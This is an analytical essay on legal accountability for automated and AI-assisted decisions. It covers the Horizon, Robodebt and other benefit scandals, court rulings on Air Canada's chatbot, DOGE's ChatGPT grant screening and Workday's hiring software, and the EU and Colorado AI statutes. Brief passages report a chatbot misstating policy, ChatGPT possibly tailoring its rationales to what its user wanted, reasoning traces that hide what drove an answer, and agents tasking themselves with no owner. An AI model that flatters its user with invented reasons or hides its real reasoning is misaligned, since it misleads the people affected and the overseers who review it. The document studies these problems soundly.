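Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, and this rule helped the Post Office win its prosecutions. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that nobody had misused the computer, that it had been working properly, and that any faults had not affected the output. The presumption has applied since Parliament repealed that section on the Law Commission's recommendation.

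Prosecutions based on Horizon began in the same year. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* reports that the Post Office had argued for the change when the Law Commission consulted on it. In court, the Post Office could produce Horizon's figures without proving that the system was reliable. The subpostmaster then needed evidence of a fault, which was largely in Fujitsu's records.

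The presumption was only part of the problem. Prosecutors already had a duty to disclose material that might help the defence, and the Post Office often failed to do so. The UK government has similarly said that changing the presumption would not stop a party from misleading the court. Under the old rule, a witness might have wrongly vouched for Horizon, but the Post Office would at least have had to produce someone for the defence to question.

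Reform has been slow. The UK government asked for views in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), which closed in April 2025. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records two proposals that the House of Lords debated in early 2026. In February, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69. Her March version would have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew both proposals.

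Lord Arbuthnot, who had long campaigned for the subpostmasters, left a meeting with the minister believing that she would act through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead. One worry about reform is that prosecutors would have to prove the reliability of every phone record and breath test. Arbuthnot responded by pointing to France, Germany and India, which require more proof and whose criminal courts, he said, still function. He also asked whether the rules for civil cases, which matter more for a disputed benefit or job application, would change. As of September 2026, the government's page still listed the call for evidence as closed, with no outcome.

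### Who answered, and after how long

| System | From complaint to finding | Who bore the consequences | Evidence that decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Late 2016 to the court's declaration in 2019: 3 years | The state paid; four serving officials received penalties; two former department heads were named | Legal advice that an average cannot prove fortnightly income |
| Dutch childcare benefits | About 2014 to the parliamentary report in 2020: 6 years | The cabinet resigned; the state paid | Internal documents and testimony under oath |
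| MiDAS | First lawsuit in 2015 to the results of the review in 2017: 2 years | The state paid | The agency's recheck of its own cases |
| Horizon | 2000 to the High Court judgment in 2019: 19 years | Mainly public money; no decisions on charges expected before 2028 | The supplier's records of errors |

In all four cases, the accused person had to disprove the institution's conclusion, usually with old records they had lost or someone else held. Robodebt recipients needed payslips from former employers, and Dutch parents needed proof of every payment. The institutions could reasonably ask people for information that only they had, but the problem was that they treated silence as proof against them.

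Insiders knew of serious problems early in at least three of the cases. The bodies meant to check the institutions often made matters worse because they relied on what the institutions told them. The Ombudsman's report protected Robodebt for more than two years, and the criminal courts accepted Horizon's figures for even longer. Effective scrutiny eventually came from a forum that could obtain internal records and rule on the whole system, not just on one person's case.

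Horizon was the case in which supplier and client could most easily blame each other, because Fujitsu held the error records and the Post Office chose whom to prosecute. Robodebt was a government's own scheme, but it still raised the problem of many hands, because one department was responsible for the law and another for the system.

The cases also fit Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone only partly. Frontline officials mostly escaped blame in the Robodebt inquiries, and the Australian Public Service Commission noted that junior staff had raised concerns and no one had listened. The clearest example is Horizon, where the operators were the subpostmasters, some of whom went to prison.

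These four cases can't show how often automated systems fail, because governments rarely hold inquiries into software that pays people correctly, and some harmful systems probably never come to light. The features that recur in these cases don't necessarily cause scandals either. Officials may also ignore warnings about projects that turn out well, and tax offices routinely ask people to prove their expenses. A better study would follow similar systems from the start, including the successful ones, and compare their mistakes with those of the staff they replaced.

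### What language models would change

A language model could have written every Robodebt recipient a polite letter naming their employer, the dates and the relevant law. The actual notices did not explain the debts, which helped critics see that something was wrong. A fluent explanation would probably have persuaded more people to pay, even if the debt came from the same bad calculation.

Claimants might also find it harder to challenge an AI agent's mistakes together. Robodebt used the same method in every case, so an argument about one woman's debt could apply to hundreds of thousands of others. A model might instead misread an email in one file and overlook a payslip in the next. Claimants would then need to find something their cases had in common, such as an instruction in the system prompt, and they would usually need a court order to see it.

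Language models could make failures easier to find. An agency can repeat the faithfulness tests on its old files, which it cannot do with a caseworker's memory. It could also use a model to pick out doubtful decisions for staff to recheck, so a review like Michigan's might take weeks instead of years. But an agency that doesn't want to find failures is unlikely to run these tests. The Robodebt department received draft legal advice in 2018 that its method was unlawful and never had the advice finalised.

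The English presumption that a computer was operating correctly is poorly suited to language models. Horizon's bugs were malfunctions, at least in principle. But a language model may be working exactly as its developer built it when it puts a made-up resignation in a summary, so showing that it was operating correctly would be almost no evidence that the summary is true.

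## Court rulings on who answers for a decision made with a model

None of those four scandals involved a language model, and courts have so far decided few disputes that do. Three cases from Canada and the United States show how judges respond when an organisation blames its software, or when a software company argues that only its customers make decisions. Of these, only the dispute over American humanities grants certainly involved a language model.

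### An airline and its chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight and asked its chatbot about discounted bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, which correctly ruled out claims after the trip. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, claimed the discount within a week and spent months trying to get it. An employee admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words", but the airline would not refund the difference.

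Moffatt had no lawyer and took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated it as a claim of negligent misrepresentation. A claimant must prove five things:

- *The company owed the claimant a duty of care.* Rivers found one because the airline was selling Moffatt a service.
- *Its statement was untrue or misleading.* The airline's own page contradicted the chatbot.
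- *It was careless in making the statement.* Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
- *The claimant reasonably relied on the statement.* The airline replied that the correct rule was one click away. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.
- *The reliance caused a loss.* Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare.

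The airline also argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers took this to mean, in his words rather than the airline's, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". The airline's actual argument was weak because companies are generally liable for what their agents tell customers.

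Rivers held that a chatbot is just part of the company's website, so it makes no difference whether wrong information comes from the chatbot or an ordinary page. This avoids the difficulty Weil raises about employers' liability, because nobody has to decide whether software can be an employee if the words on a company's website count as the company's own. Rivers ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

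Rivers gave little reasoning on carelessness. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used, and Rivers did not discuss how the airline had tested or monitored it. He wrote that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, but under the legal test he applied, it is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care. A company with good testing records could argue that it had done so. Air Canada did not make that argument, and it relied on contract terms without producing them.

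In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the lawyer Barry Sookman calls the tribunal's decision an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Business Law Today points out that the tribunal is not a court and that its decisions do not bind courts. The ruling would also do little for the warehouse worker, because she never relied on the refusal letter. It might help her if the agency's chatbot had given her the wrong appeal deadline, though the agency could still dispute that it owed her a duty of care.

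### Humanities grants and ChatGPT

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that funds research, archives, museums and teaching. Congress gave its chairperson the power to award grants, normally after a council has reviewed the applications. In early 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), as far as the law allowed. NEH staff rated grants from the previous four years as having a high, medium, low or no connection with DEI. Then Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House body that was cutting federal spending. Neither had worked in government or managed grants before.

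Fox used ChatGPT to look again at the grants for which staff had found no connection:

1. He took the short description of each grant from a spreadsheet. He and Cavanaugh did not read the applications.
2. He gave ChatGPT each description with the same question, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" It had to begin with yes or no and explain itself in under 120 characters.
3. He copied the answers and explanations into a spreadsheet, in a column headed "DEI Rationale".
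4. He combined these answers with the staff's ratings to make the lists of grants to cancel.

Fox did not define DEI for ChatGPT and did not know how it interpreted the term. ChatGPT answered yes for a whaling museum, the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany and old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra. Its explanation for the recordings was that sharing "valuable cultural heritage" promotes inclusion.

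Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, did not know that Fox had used ChatGPT. He wrote to Fox that there was no justification for cancelling projects whose rationale showed no DEI component, but added, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. In early April, DOGE sent more than 1,400 cancellations, covering over $100 million, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom.

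One version of the letter gave a disputed explanation, citing the agency's changed priorities and the grantee's failure to comply with the terms of the grant. It did not mention DEI or ChatGPT, and nobody had checked whether the grantees had complied.

Scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and individual grantees sued the NEH, DOGE and several officials. On 7 May 2026, in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, Judge Colleen McMahon of the federal district court in Manhattan ruled for them on three grounds:

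- *Lack of power.* No statute allowed DOGE to cancel the grants. McMahon found that DOGE had made the decisions and that McDonald's signature was "simply a fig leaf".
- *Free speech.* The government had withdrawn money from private scholars because of the views it thought their projects expressed, and because the previous administration had awarded the grants.
- *Equal protection.* It had used race, ethnicity, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to choose which grants to end.

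The government argued that if anything had sorted the grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon rejected this and held that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", because DOGE's staff chose the tool, wrote the question, set the criterion and adopted the answers. Fox called the answers an intermediate step, but neither he nor the government could name one grant that he had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT. McMahon wrote that such classifications are "the Government's own for constitutional purposes" once officials adopt them in an official action.

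This reasoning would apply to many other uses of a model, but it is strongest when the facts are this extreme. A benefits agency might not have written the prompt, and its caseworkers might reject some drafts. If the agent sent refusals without approval, no official would have adopted any particular letter. A court could probably still reach the same result because the agency chose the tool and let it decide, but the court would have to extend McMahon's reasoning slightly.

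The ruling does not divide responsibility among individuals. Fox and Cavanaugh were defendants only in their official capacities, so any order against them was in effect an order against the government. McMahon required the government to withdraw the cancellations and notify the grantees, but she awarded no damages and did not order immediate payment. Grantees who want to enforce a right to payment may have to sue separately in the Court of Federal Claims.

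### The prompts as evidence of motive

The government first produced 27 documents, all from the NEH, as its full record of the decision. They did not show who had chosen the grants or by what criteria, and the plaintiffs nearly had to argue their case without knowing about ChatGPT. In December 2025 McMahon ruled that the record was incomplete and allowed the plaintiffs to seek more. The government then handed over about 3,700 further documents, including the spreadsheets with Fox's question and ChatGPT's answers.

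The additional evidence changed the outcome on one point, whether DOGE had exceeded its powers. In 2025, before any of it was available, McMahon decided that the plaintiffs had not shown they were likely to succeed on that argument. After seeing the emails, spreadsheets and testimony, she ruled for them on it too.

The free speech claim depended on motive. The government may set priorities for its spending, but it may not withdraw a grant from a private speaker because it dislikes the speaker's views. Courts usually have to infer such a motive from circumstances, but here an official had typed the criterion into a text box and applied it to one grant after another. McMahon considered that the only purpose of asking whether a grant related "at all" to DEI was to find disfavoured views.

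Two of the answers also came close to a controlled comparison. ChatGPT answered yes for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, because recognising their contributions fitted "the principles of DEI". It answered no for a programme in which veterans and other West Texans would read war literature, because the programme "focuses on veterans". McMahon concluded that the answers differed because of the Chinese American veterans' ethnicity. Fox strengthened this evidence by defending ChatGPT's answers under oath. He agreed that a documentary about the Colfax massacre, in which Black people were killed during Reconstruction, counted as DEI because it concerned "a singular race".

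The government accepted that it had ended grants because of their perceived connection with DEI, and DOGE had said so on social media, so the prompts were not the only proof of the reason. They probably mattered more to the equal protection claim, because the government denied that it had classified grants by protected characteristics. That denial would have been harder to contradict if an official had applied the criterion without writing it down.

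A model's text can be used this way even if its explanations are not faithful in the sense of the hint tests. ChatGPT's rationale might not describe what produced its yes. McMahon suggested that it may have inferred what Fox wanted and supplied reasons to match, but she had no test of this, and it did answer no for some grants. Whether the rationale was faithful made little difference to the case, because the plaintiffs had to prove why the government cancelled the grants, and they could do so by showing that officials had asked the question and acted on the answer. A claimant who wants to know what led a model to refuse her has a harder task.

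The identical prompt also helped the grantees sue together. The government argued that a court would have to examine each grant to see whether ChatGPT had labelled it correctly. McMahon replied that the labels' accuracy did not matter, because a label was enough to mark a grant for cancellation, and she certified a class of grantees. An agency that uses one system prompt for every claim could face the same argument for a class action.

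Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald had used Signal, a messaging app, and some of the messages were lost. McMahon refused to penalise the government for this, because the plaintiffs had won without the messages and had not proved that anyone had destroyed them to keep them out of the case. But the prompts survived in a spreadsheet. If Fox had typed his questions into a chat window and kept only a final list, the plaintiffs might have had much less evidence to show McMahon.

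### The appeal over the grants

The government appealed on 6 July 2026 and had to comply with the ruling in the meantime, according to the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs. ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs had brought their own appeal over the closure of NEH offices and programmes, and that the court was due to hear it on 29 May.

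The government could win its appeal without showing that ChatGPT was to blame. One of its main arguments is that grant disputes are contract disputes, which belong in the Court of Federal Claims. The Supreme Court accepted versions of that argument in two emergency orders in 2025. McMahon ruled that those orders did not apply because the plaintiffs before her were enforcing the Constitution and the limits of DOGE's power, not a contract. If the appeals court disagrees, it may never consider her reasoning about AI.

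Her equal protection ruling may also be open to challenge. ChatGPT sorted projects by their subject, and a scholar of any race can study Black history. McMahon treated the labels as explicit racial classifications, which the government can rarely justify. An appeal court could decide that they classify projects by topic and viewpoint, which would leave only the free speech ruling to cover them. Neither argument would affect her finding that DOGE had no power to cancel the grants, because that finding doesn't depend on Fox's use of ChatGPT.

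### Suing the supplier of hiring software

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used software company Workday's hiring platform, and all of them rejected him. In 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, in federal court in California. He alleges that its screening tools put applicants at a disadvantage because of their race, age or disability. Workday denies this and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

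American laws against discrimination at work apply to employers and employment agencies, among others, but it was not obvious that they applied to a software supplier. Mobley relied on the statutes' definition of "employer", which includes an employer's "agent" in the legal sense of a person or company that acts on behalf of another. The alleged agent is Workday, not its software, so the argument does not require a court to treat an AI system as a legal person.

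In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed this argument to go forward. She rejected the alternative theory that Workday was an employment agency, because it did not find workers for employers as such agencies do. But she found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had handed Workday part of the screening they traditionally did themselves, and that its tools recommended some applicants and rejected others. One of his rejections had arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. Lin contrasted Workday's tools with software that only carries out the employer's instructions, such as a spreadsheet that filters applicants by a rule the employer wrote.

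Lin dismissed Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination but let him pursue a claim of *disparate impact*, which concerns a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. This type of claim suits disputes over opaque software because Mobley can use statistics about how a tool treats large numbers of applicants, without having to establish why it rejected him on a particular night.

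The statute's wording gives Workday a reasonable reply. "Any agent" could mean only that an employer must answer for what its agents do, without making the agents liable themselves. The federal appeals court for the western states read the phrase that way in 1993, in a case about individual managers, though a company that takes over part of the hiring process is in a somewhat different position. An agent also normally acts under the control of the person it represents, and a supplier that sells the same product to thousands of employers may not be under the control of any of them.

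Two weeks before Lin's ruling, the Supreme Court made it harder to answer such objections by citing a regulator's opinion. *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* ended the practice of accepting a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so judges must now decide the best reading themselves. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the discrimination laws, had filed a brief supporting Mobley's argument. That brief can still persuade a judge, but it doesn't settle what "agent" means. *Loper Bright* seems to have a limited effect on Lin's ruling about agents, because Lin could rely on the statute's words and earlier cases.

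*Loper Bright* may matter more to the age claims. The age discrimination statute's provision on disparate impact refers to a person's status "as an employee", and two federal appeals courts have held that it does not protect job applicants. The Commission's regulations interpret it to cover applicants, but after *Loper Bright* courts no longer have to defer to that interpretation. If a higher court agreed with Workday that the provision excludes applicants, the claims for applicants over 40 could fail even if Workday remained an agent of the employers for other purposes.

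Those age claims have become the largest part of the case. In May 2025 Lin preliminarily certified a collective action for people aged 40 or over who had applied for jobs through Workday's platform since September 2020 and whom the platform had not recommended. Preliminary certification means that their claims look similar enough for the court to notify them, and they must then opt in to join. Lin can reverse the certification once she has seen the evidence. Workday objected that the group might be enormous, since employers had used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in that period. Lin did not think the scale of the alleged discrimination was a reason not to notify people.

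Neither ruling found that Workday's tools discriminate. The litigation was still producing rulings in June 2026, more than three years after Mobley sued.

### Deployers, suppliers and developers compared

| | Moffatt | Humanities grants | Mobley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant | The airline | The NEH, DOGE and officials | The software supplier |
| What it argued about the software | It was not liable for what the chatbot told customers | ChatGPT, not the government, classified the grants | Its customers make the hiring decisions |
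| Legal basis of the claim | Negligent misrepresentation | The Constitution and the limits of DOGE's power | Discrimination law, through the word "agent" |
| Outside the case | Whoever supplied the chatbot | OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT | The employers |
| Result | An order to pay C$812.02 | Cancellations void; government appealing | Claims allowed to proceed; no finding of discrimination in 2024 or 2025 |

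In both cases against a deployer, the argument that the software was responsible failed. Rivers and McMahon both treated the software as something the institution used, so neither had to decide how intelligent or autonomous it was. Mobley's case does not weaken this principle, because an employer that passes its screening to a supplier generally remains liable for discrimination. Lin's ruling adds the supplier as a second party that might have to answer.

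Suppliers and developers are harder to hold liable. The constitutional rules on free speech and discrimination bind only the government, so the grantees could not have brought the same claims against OpenAI. Moffatt dealt only with the airline. Workday is being sued because discrimination statutes contain the word "agent" and because it allegedly does part of its customers' hiring. If Workday's tools ran on another company's language model, an applicant would struggle to show that the employers had also delegated hiring to that company. In the warehouse worker's case, the closest equivalent to Workday is the integrator that wrote the prompt, but she could not simply reuse Mobley's argument because her case concerns unemployment benefits rather than employment.

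Lin's distinction between deciding and following instructions could also affect how suppliers design and describe their products. A supplier that wants to avoid being the employer's agent has a reason to present its software as a passive tool that the employer configures. This could be an improvement if employers gained real control over the criteria, but it would be less useful if the supplier only added a settings page and a contract clause.

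### How far early rulings reach

These decisions have different legal force. Rivers's decision binds only Moffatt and Air Canada. McMahon's binds the government in its dealings with the grantees, but another district judge could disagree with her, even in the same courthouse. Lin's 2024 ruling assumed that Mobley's allegations were true, as judges must when a defendant asks them to dismiss a case at that stage. The appeal over the grants could lead to a decision by a federal appeals court, which would bind the trial courts in its region.

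The defences in these cases were also unusually weak. An employee argued Air Canada's case and left out the contract. DOGE's staff wrote a vague question, ignored the acting chairman's objections and could not point to any answer they had overruled. Institutions with better defences may settle quietly or win on a procedural point, so the published rulings are a poor sample of all disputes. Blaming the chatbot has failed, but the rulings give little indication of how a court would treat an agency that tested its system, gave reviewers enough time and still sent a wrong letter.

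Careful testing could defeat a negligence claim against such an agency, but it would help less against a claim that the decision itself was unlawful, such as the warehouse worker's appeal.

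## Statutory duties of developers and deployers, and how organisations carry them out

Courts judge a decision after someone has complained about it, but legislators in the European Union and Colorado have set out in advance what suppliers of AI systems and the institutions that use them must do. Most of these duties have not yet taken effect, so the evidence of practice comes from interviews with people who build or supervise such systems and from audits of New York's older rules.

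### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act of 2024 reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. Some are part of products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Others count as high-risk because of what they do, such as deciding who gets public benefits, sorting job applicants or scoring people for credit. An agent that drafts benefit refusals would probably fall in the second group, although the Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work and do not profile anyone.

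The provider, which for most institutions is the integrator, must write technical documentation showing that the system complies and build the system to keep logs automatically. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that companies with fewer than 750 staff and limited turnover can now use simplified documentation. Many integrators probably qualify. The provider must also design the system for human oversight. Under Article 14 (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions and remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output. Awareness of that tendency is a modest aim, given the limits of training that Green found.

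The European Commission's *Article 26*, part of its online guide to the Act, sets out the deployer's side. The deployer must:

- follow the provider's instructions and, where it controls the input data, make sure they are relevant and representative;
- give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- monitor the system, and if it seems to endanger people's health, safety or rights, suspend it and tell the supplier and the regulator;
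- keep the logs under its control for at least six months;
- tell people that it is using the system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

Public authorities may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's register. Before using a high-risk system, public bodies and private companies that provide public services must assess how it could affect fundamental rights, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*. So must companies that use such systems to score credit or price life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Recital 96* gives social services, healthcare and housing as examples of public services. A private employer that screens job applicants is not among the organisations listed.

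These duties might have changed little for the warehouse worker. The agency could train the caseworker and give them the authority to reject drafts, but still allow only two minutes per letter, unless a regulator decided that "necessary support" includes time. The agency's logs might contain the model's reasoning only in encrypted form, and if the worker's appeal took longer than six months, the agency might already have deleted them.

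### Later dates and older systems

The duties for stand-alone systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start to 2 December 2027. For systems built into products, the date is now 2 August 2028. According to the preamble, the EU delayed the duties because technical standards and national regulators were not ready.

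A system already on the market on the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but a private employer could use an unchanged system indefinitely. The exemption applies to the type and model, so an integrator could keep selling an old product to new customers. Systems built on language models rarely stay unchanged for long, because developers keep replacing the models. The compliance date for many integrators could therefore depend on whether a new model counts as a significant design change.

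The AI literacy duty already applies to every deployer, but the Omnibus weakened it. The Act originally required organisations to ensure that staff who work with AI had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Now organisations need only take measures to support it, without guaranteeing that anyone reaches a particular level. For now, the Act requires a benefits agency to do something about training its caseworkers, but not to check that they can spot a bad draft.

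### When the deployer becomes the provider

According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer can take on the provider's duties without building a system, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The rule about purpose could surprise institutions. An agency that licenses a general chatbot for office work, then lets caseworkers use it to decide claims, has probably become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then have to provide the documentation, logs and design for oversight that it would normally expect from an integrator.

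The original provider is no longer responsible for that system as a provider, but it must help the new provider by supplying technical documentation, describing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. It does not have to help if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company could therefore add one sentence to its terms and leave the agency with all of the provider's duties but little information about the system.

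Integrators are in a better position, because anyone who supplies a model, tool or component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider what information and technical access they will give. The Omnibus added fines for breaking this rule. Free open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. Requiring a written agreement seems awkward for a model that anyone can download without signing anything. The agreement addresses part of the gap that Chaturvedi and colleagues expected between the deployer and the developer. But it is between the integrator and the developer, and both can still protect their trade secrets, so the agency may learn only what the integrator passes on.

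### Colorado's lighter law

Colorado passed a broader AI act in 2024. It imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers and required risk-management programmes and impact assessments, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The AI company xAI sued to stop the act, and the US Justice Department joined the suit in April 2026. On 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The state's attorney general also promised not to enforce the old act that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape*.

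Colorado's governor signed a replacement for the 2024 act on 14 May. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 and drops the earlier act's duty of care, risk-management programmes and impact assessments. xAI's suit challenged the 2024 act, so a challenge to the new one would need new arguments against much lighter duties.

The new act covers software that "materially influences" decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, credit, healthcare and public benefits. The software's output must be more than a trivial factor and affect the outcome. A tool used solely to summarise, organise or draft information for human review is exempt. The drafting tool that the Stanford team tried on Colorado's unemployment claims would probably qualify for that exemption, because it suggested questions and did not recommend an outcome. The agent in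 the warehouse worker's case drafted a refusal, which is close to a recommendation, so the act would probably cover it. A tool that only summarises seems to be exempt, even if its summary leaves out the worker's account.

It is also unclear whether a state agency is a deployer at all. The act lists public benefits among the decisions it covers, but defines a deployer as "a person doing business in Colorado". If the agency does count, a claimant would have these rights:

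1. Before the decision, the agency must give notice that it uses such software. A prominent public notice is enough.
2. Within 30 days of a refusal, it must describe the decision and the software's role in plain language. It must also explain how to request more information, such as the software's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data.
3. If she asks, it must tell her how to correct wrong facts and offer a human review of the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

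Davis Polk points out that the 2024 act would also have required a statement of the principal reasons for the decision. Under the new act, a letter might comply by stating that the agency refused the claim and that software had assessed the documents and recommended refusal. Benefits law may still entitle the claimant to reasons, but the AI statute would not add to that entitlement. Her right to correct facts could be more useful, because the entry recording a resignation is factual. That entry is also in dispute, however, so the agency might reply that it has nothing to correct.

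The act's definition of human review is better than those in most of the policies Green examined. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, be trained for the task, consider the available primary evidence and not default to the software's output. A caseworker who spent two minutes on the letter would not meet this standard, but the act requires the review only after a refusal and only on request. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the "principal factors" behind the output. It may be impossible to provide that information for a language model, given how often reasoning traces omitted the hint that had changed an answer.

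Developers must give deployers a description of the system's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data, along with instructions for human review, and tell them about significant updates. These duties apply only if the developer marketed, configured or sold the system for such decisions. A company does not count as a developer if its component is used in such a system without its actual knowledge, so these duties may often not apply to the maker of a general-purpose model.

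| | EU AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | Colorado's act |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 December 2027, with exemptions for older systems | 1 January 2027 |
| Records the deployer keeps | System logs, at least six months | Proof of compliance, at least three years |
| Human involvement | Competent overseers while the system is in use | A review on request after an adverse decision |
| Impact assessment | Public bodies and some companies | None |
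| Enforcement | National regulators, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | The attorney general |

Colorado's longer period for keeping records is less helpful than it looks because the act does not expressly require the deployer to keep the system prompt, the draft or the caseworker's edits. It requires records that show compliance, such as version numbers and lists of changes.

The attorney general published draft rules on 11 August, invited comments until at least 26 October and must adopt final rules by 1 January. The rules are supposed to clarify how deployers should describe the software's role and how human review should work. Davis Polk describes the act's start date as conditional on the rules being ready, but the statute sets 1 January without that condition.

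### How Colorado divides the fault

The act also sets out how courts divide fault between developers and deployers, but only in state-law discrimination lawsuits. Each party is liable for its share of the fault. Courts cannot assign a share to the claimant unless existing law already allows it, which closes one route for the blame leakage that Nguyen and colleagues found. The act creates no joint liability, so a job applicant who won $100,000 would probably lose $30,000 of it if a developer with 30% of the fault went bankrupt. Nguyen and colleagues proposed the opposite rule for careless use of generative AI.

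A developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, advertised, configured or agreed to. If an employer used shift-planning software to rank job applicants, the employer would bear all the fault. This gives developers a reason to describe their products narrowly. But advertising also counts, so a developer could not easily advertise a tool for hiring and then rule out that use in the small print.

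Contracts cannot undo this division. An employer's promise to reimburse the developer for discrimination caused by the developer's own conduct is void, and so is a developer's promise to reimburse the employer for discrimination caused by the employer's. The exception is a use the developer never intended, provided the developer gave the deployer the required documents. Either party can still buy insurance. For discrimination, voiding these promises addresses the Singapore working group's worry that the stronger company would use its contract to push the risk onto the weaker one.

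Colorado's wording might also help people who, like Derek Mobley, have to argue that a software supplier was the employer's "agent". Under the act, a developer "may be held liable" in discrimination suits. But the act creates no new right to sue, so a developer will probably reply that it is liable only if the older discrimination laws already cover it. Deployers have less room to argue, because under the act using the software is no defence to any legal obligation, much as Rivers and McMahon had held.

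The warehouse worker does not allege discrimination, so the rules on fault would not apply to her. If the agency ignored her request for a review, she could not sue under the act, because only the attorney general can enforce the right to a review. Until 2030, the attorney general usually has to give the offender 60 days to fix the violation first. The federal AI Agent Accountability Act is still only a proposal.

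### Who owns an agent's action inside an organisation

A statute can name the deployer, but the deployer still has to decide which of its people answers for the software. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Flechais (2026), in *To LLM, or Not to LLM*, interviewed 33 designers and developers at three large technology companies for about an hour each, then went back to 15 of them to refine the conclusions. They asked open questions about when people had used, limited or abandoned language models. The interviewees repeatedly distinguished between "tools" and "teammates", although the researchers had not mentioned either term.

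Interviewees were usually comfortable when a model made suggestions and a person decided, because the person could defend the result. Once the model shared in the judgement, a designer of user research said, "it's not obvious who owns the outcome anymore". Teams then narrowed the model's task, added review steps or gave up the project, even when they expected the model to do the job well. They were happier using a model as a "teammate" for brainstorming, where a person still made the final choice.

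These teams thought about responsibility before launch, which is encouraging, but calling a model a tool does not give anyone control over it. Some interviewees designed their screens and workflows to keep the person in charge, though this might mean a real checkpoint or simply an approval button. Colorado's exemption for drafting tools also gives companies a legal reason to prefer calling a model a tool. The study explains how the interviewees reasoned, but it can't show whether the review steps they added caught any errors.

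Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, found more confusion among people who govern AI in companies that are rapidly adding agents. They interviewed 10 practitioners and experts and surveyed 370 executives. Some companies let employees without technical training build their own agents, and now have thousands that nobody properly monitors. The interviewees knew that regulators hold the deployer responsible, but said it could be hard to keep a human watching every agent. They feared agents "tasking themselves indefinitely" with no clear owner to stop them. Nearly all wanted to start with a register of which agents exist and who owns each one.

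An employee who builds an unregistered agent to rank job applicants may change the purpose of a general-purpose system. Under the EU Act, that would make the employer the provider of a high-risk system, possibly without any manager knowing.

Agents also often run with the access rights of whoever created them. One interviewee in healthcare described how a colleague without access to patient records could reach them through someone else's agent. In a benefits office, a caseworker might receive a summary based on files they are not allowed to open, and would then be approving something they could not check.

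In the survey, 80.2% of the executives rated automatic blocks on agents that break policy as critical or highly critical, and 76.1% said the same of audit trails. For human oversight of high-impact decisions, the paper reports only the 40% who chose the top rating, so the figures don't show that executives value oversight less. The survey measures what executives want, and doesn't show whether their companies have these controls.

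Interviewees also called reasoning traces a "gold-mine" for finding faults, because the traces show the steps that led to a decision. That seems reasonable for the record of which tools an agent used, but the hint tests suggest that the agent's stated reasons for using them are less trustworthy.

Both authors work for Credo AI, which sells software for governing AI, and they propose an "agent card" that such software could fill in automatically. They describe their methods in one sentence. Their interviews are fair evidence that the ownership problem exists, but not of how many companies have it.

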